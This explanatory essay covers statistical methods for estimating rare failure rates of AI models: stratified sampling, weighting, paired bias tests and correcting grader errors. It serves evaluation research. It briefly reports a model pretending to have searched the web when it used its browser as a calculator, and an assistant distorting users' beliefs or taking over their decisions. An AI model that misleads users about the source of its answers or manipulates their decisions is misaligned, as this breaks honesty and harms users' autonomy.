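Subjective: 0.44 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0438

Factual: 0.56 × √(0.002 × 0.998) ≈ 0.0250

The factual stratum gets 0.0250/(0.0438 + 0.0250), or about 36% of the sample, even though its conversations fail only a fifth as often. It has more conversations, and because the standard deviation involves a square root, a fifth of the failure rate still gives nearly half the standard deviation.

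With 10,000 gradings, the tester would therefore take 6,360 subjective conversations and 3,640 factual ones, and would expect about 64 failures in the first group and 7 in the second. Dividing 71 by 10,000 gives 0.71%, which is too high because the sample contains too many subjective conversations. To correct this, the tester counts each failure as many times as the number of conversations it stands for, which is one divided by the probability of selecting it:

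| | Chance of selection | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 6,360/440,000 = 1.45% | 69.2 | 64 | 4,428 |
| Factual | 3,640/560,000 = 0.65% | 153.8 | 7 | 1,077 |

The total is 5,505 failures in a million conversations, or 0.55%, which is almost exactly right. This is called inverse-probability weighting.

The gain in precision is modest. In the example, Neyman's rule gives the same precision as a simple random sample with about 14% fewer gradings. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, saved 15% to 28% on four real benchmarks. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers varied.

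Neyman's rule requires the tester to know the standard deviations before grading anything. A tester who assumes that factual conversations never fail will set their standard deviation to zero, sample none of them, and never find out if that assumption is wrong. Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant to every stratum's estimated standard deviation, so that questions on which the smaller model's confidence seems high still get sampled. Their proof that the weighted estimate is right on average also requires at least one graded answer from every stratum. A subjectivity filter violates this condition because it gives factual conversations no chance of selection, and no weight can correct for that. *TS-Neyman* revises the allocation as results come in, so a tester could start with a rough guess at the standard deviations.

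The rule is also designed only to estimate the overall rate. Seven failures in 3,640 factual conversations are compatible with a failure rate from about 0.08% to 0.4%, so a tester who wants to detect a doubling of that rate will need to grade many more factual conversations than the rule recommends.

### When a sample contains no failures

Suppose the tester grades 3,000 factual conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^3000. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives about 0.1%. At any higher rate, a clean sample would be less than 5% likely. The general version is called the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here the limit still allows for 560 failures a week.

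The 5% is a convention. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records match a description, uses 10% instead. That lowers the limit to about 2.3/n, or 0.077% for 3,000 conversations, but it also makes the limit wrong more often.

The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automatic grader that caught only about a fifth of the defects in a working system. If a grader like that flagged nothing in 3,000 conversations, the upper limit on the true failure rate would be about 0.5%, not 0.1%. If nobody has checked the grader against human judgments, the absence of flags sets no upper limit.

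Some failures are so rare that ordinary sampling usually misses them. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small model to write code that compares secret tokens safely. An ordinary comparison can leak information, because the time it takes depends on how much of the token matches. Two thousand attempts typically produced no unsafe code either before or after the training, which was too few to tell whether the training had helped. Finding out by ordinary sampling took a few hundred thousand attempts.

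Their more efficient method reverses the effect of the training and continues in that direction until the failure is common. They measure the failure rate there and use it to estimate the rate in the real model. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) also makes a model fail more often, but then corrects for this by weighting. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 200 times as often as the real one would, that answer counts as 1/200 of a failure. The method uses the same idea as weighting conversations by their chance of selection, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model makes different mistakes from the real one. When Reichherzer and colleagues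 tried weighting on one of their coding tasks, their estimate was little more than 1% of the true rate.

Angell and colleagues also show why one answer per request can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they sent each request once. When they sent each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

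Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) use repeated answers of this kind to predict the worst case in a much larger set of requests. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest estimates. With 900 test requests, 86% of their forecasts of misuse for 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They assume that the test requests come from the same population as the real ones, so a developer who tested only requests for advice couldn't use the method to forecast faulty code.

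### Sampling real conversations

OpenAI has tried sampling from nearly everything people ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers compared these forecasts with what the model actually did. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

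They also compared their forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the random sample got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. This is good evidence that a model's behaviour on hand-picked hard cases is a poor guide to how its failure rate will change in ordinary use. The random-sample forecasts were less good at estimating the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely moved.

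One of the failures was that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers found that their method would have revealed this before release. A request that involves a calculation would probably count as factual, so a subjectivity filter might well have discarded the conversations that showed the problem, even though misleading users about the source of an answer is plainly a matter of honesty. The method greatly underestimated how common the behaviour would be in GPT-5.4, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2, mainly because the test setup didn't match the real one closely enough.

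Even this sample left out business accounts, programmers who use OpenAI's models through their own software, its coding tool Codex, and any conversation with an attached file, so it missed much of the technical work people do with these models. It was also small enough, at about 700,000 conversations, that the researchers could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour reliably only if it occurred in at least 0.00286% of them, or about 20 cases. For much rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling.

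Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to detect a large change in the rate of factual failures, but not a small one.

### Weighting failures by severity

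So far, a pushy opinion about where to go on holiday and a missing warning about a child's medicine have each counted as one failure. Suppose instead that the factual failures are all faulty code or medical errors, and the tester counts each of them ten times. The 1,120 factual failures then count as 11,200, against 4,400 subjective ones. The factual share rises from 20% to 72%, so the stratum that the filter discards now accounts for most of the weighted total.

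Any weight above about 3.9 reverses the order, because there are 3.9 subjective failures for each factual one. But the result depends on how many of the factual failures are serious. If only a quarter of them deserve the tenfold weight, the factual total is 3,640 and the subjective total is still larger. Some subjective failures, such as encouraging a delusion, are also serious and would need higher weights.

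Weights can also change which model looks better:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective failure rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Factual failure rate | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Failures per million conversations | 5,520 | 4,440 |
| The same, with factual failures counted ten times | 15,600 | 24,600 |

Model B is better if all failures count equally, and Model A is better if a factual failure counts more than about twice as much as a subjective one. More data would make the failure rates more precise but would not determine this weight. The weight reflects how bad one kind of failure is compared with the other, so choosing it is the same kind of judgment as choosing c in the assertion threshold, c/(b + c). Setting a pass mark also requires such a judgment, because a developer who refuses to release a model with a failure rate above 0.5% has decided how much harm to users would justify a delay.

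Counting every failure once is also a judgment, because it gives every failure the same weight. It is also not obvious what to count. Pinterest counts views instead of posts when it measures how much of its content breaks its rules, so a post that a million people see counts a million times as much as one that a single person sees (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Similarly, if an assistant writes flawed code for a shop's website, the assistant's developer could count the flaw once, because one programmer asked for the code, or once for every customer whose data it exposes.

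A tester could leave the choice of weights to readers by publishing a separate failure rate for each stratum, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and let others act on them. This is a good idea, but the weights affect the sample as well as the final score. Giving factual failures ten times the weight multiplies their stratum's standard deviation in Neyman's rule by ten, which raises that stratum's share of the sample from 36% to 85%. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) proves a similar result for forecasting, where a common way of weighting rare events can shift the best allocation from proportional samples to equal ones. So a tester needs some idea of which failures matter most before deciding what to grade.

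### Finding a biased policy with paired tests

None of these methods will find a biased response policy whose individual answers all look acceptable. They would also miss a rise in vulnerable code like the one CrowdStrike reported for the Tibetan control system, from 19% to 27.2%. Suppose users request such code in 20 of the million weekly conversations. A rise of 8.2 percentage points would add fewer than two vulnerable programs a week. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would probably contain none of the 20, and even grading all million would show no noticeable change in the overall rate.

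A paired test creates the comparison on purpose. The tester sends the same request twice, changing only a detail that shouldn't matter, and repeats this with many requests. The number of answers needed in each of the two groups, or arms, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.19 and 0.272, n is about 410. CrowdStrike had 250 answers per setting, which gives about 59% power by the same formula.

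The 410 answers should come from 410 different tasks. CrowdStrike ran 50 tasks five times each, and answers to the same task tend to be alike. If a model nearly always mishandles passwords, running a password task five times reveals little more than running it once. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3 and each arm needs about 1,230 answers. Using the same tasks in both arms can offset much of this increase, because a hard task is hard in both. But if mentioning Tibet affects some tasks and not others, the tester needs more tasks, and extra runs of the same ones won't help much.

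Testing many details at once also requires larger samples. With 120 settings compared against a baseline, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about six false alarms even if no setting had an effect. A common precaution is to divide the 5% by 120, which raises the required sample from 410 to about 1,000 answers per arm.

The same grader should also score both arms at the same time. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that a gap of 0.083 between two sets of results shrank to 0.002 when the researchers measured both together. The original gap was about as large as the one CrowdStrike found. The researchers also found that an earlier grader had exaggerated one kind of misbehaviour about twofold, and more for some arms than for others. In a test about Tibet, it would therefore make sense to remove the place name from the code before grading.

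### The case for filtering

A tester with a limited budget still has good reasons to concentrate on subjective conversations. In the example, it takes about 100 gradings to find a subjective failure and 500 to find a factual one. Factual conversations may also cost more to grade, because someone has to run the code or ask a doctor. The usual adjustment is to divide each stratum's figure in Neyman's rule by the square root of the cost of grading one conversation. If a factual conversation costs four times as much, the factual share of the sample falls from 36% to 22%, so the extra cost justifies grading fewer factual conversations but not leaving them out.

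Another reason to analyse fewer conversations in detail is that it limits how much private information a company can expose, such as users' symptoms or their employers' code. A subjectivity filter helps only partly, because a model still has to read every conversation to sort it.

The strongest reason is that graders make mistakes, and when real failures are rare, most of a grader's flags can be wrong. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures but also wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. In 10,000 subjective conversations with a true failure rate of 1%, it will flag 90 real failures and 99 good conversations, so nearly half its flags are right. In 10,000 factual conversations with a true failure rate of 0.2%, it will flag 18 real failures and about 100 good conversations, so only 15% of its flags are right and the apparent failure rate is 1.18%.

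If the tester knows the grader's error rates, a standard formula corrects for them:

True rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate)/(catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the factual stratum this is (0.0118 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or 0.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction and estimates both error rates from a set of answers that people have also graded. But when failures are rare, the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 1.1% and the tester believed it was 1%, the corrected figure would be about 0.31%, roughly one and a half times the true failure rate. This is why Dobi and colleagues focus above all on reducing false alarms when they write instructions for their grader.

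*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that didn't control this noise. At MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, automatic graders flagged 140,000 failures in six months, and a second model contradicted 94% of the flags. One day, an update to the model behind the factual-accuracy grader cut the pass rate from 97% to 11%, although the answers were no worse. Staff were spending time on false alarms instead of real problems.

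The company fixed this without dropping factual answers. It now raises an alert only when every run of a grader agrees, and for some kinds of failure it requires several runs. It also chose a suitable model for each grader and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear, serious failures count. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%, and the graders still caught all 570 severe failures the team had invented as a test. The drawback is that several of the new instructions require the grader to pass any judgment call, and most of the values in a factual answer, such as how much to say about a side effect, are judgment calls.

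A filter is also easier to defend when someone has checked what it removes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant was distorting users' beliefs or taking over their decisions. They first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. They also tested this filter on conversations with known problems, and it kept almost 90% of those whose problems were moderate or severe. Huang and colleagues checked only whether their filter sorted conversations correctly by subjectivity. In the invented example, a filter could do that perfectly and still lose 20% of the failures.

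Sharma and colleagues also found that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for this kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up around 40% of the total. It was sensible to look mostly at personal conversations for their question, but a search for insecure code would still need to include software conversations.

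### Three views of factual answers

If factual answers are neutral, a test of a model's values can leave them out. A tester could support this decision by grading 3,000 factual answers once with a reliable grader. If none showed a problem, the rate of problems would probably be below 0.1%, and the tester could repeat the check after each major update.

If factual answers are rarely value-laden, it makes sense to sample them thinly, but not as thinly as one might expect. Suppose they fail 0.02% of the time, a tenth of the rate in the example. Neyman's rule still gives them about 15% of the sample, or roughly 1,500 conversations out of 10,000. Most samples of that size would contain no failures, but they would still reveal a large increase. If an update raised the rate to 1%, the next sample would contain about 15 failures.

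If values show up only in a model's overall policy for answering factual questions, and not in individual answers, grading more answers one at a time won't reveal them. Testers need to compare answers to pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. With 410 answers per arm, 10,000 gradings allow about 12 comparisons, so testers have to choose which details to vary. They can take the tasks from real conversations, which makes the model less likely to recognise a test. But a paired test can find only the biases that testers thought to look for, while a random sample can reveal unexpected failures, such as a model claiming to have searched the web when it was doing arithmetic.
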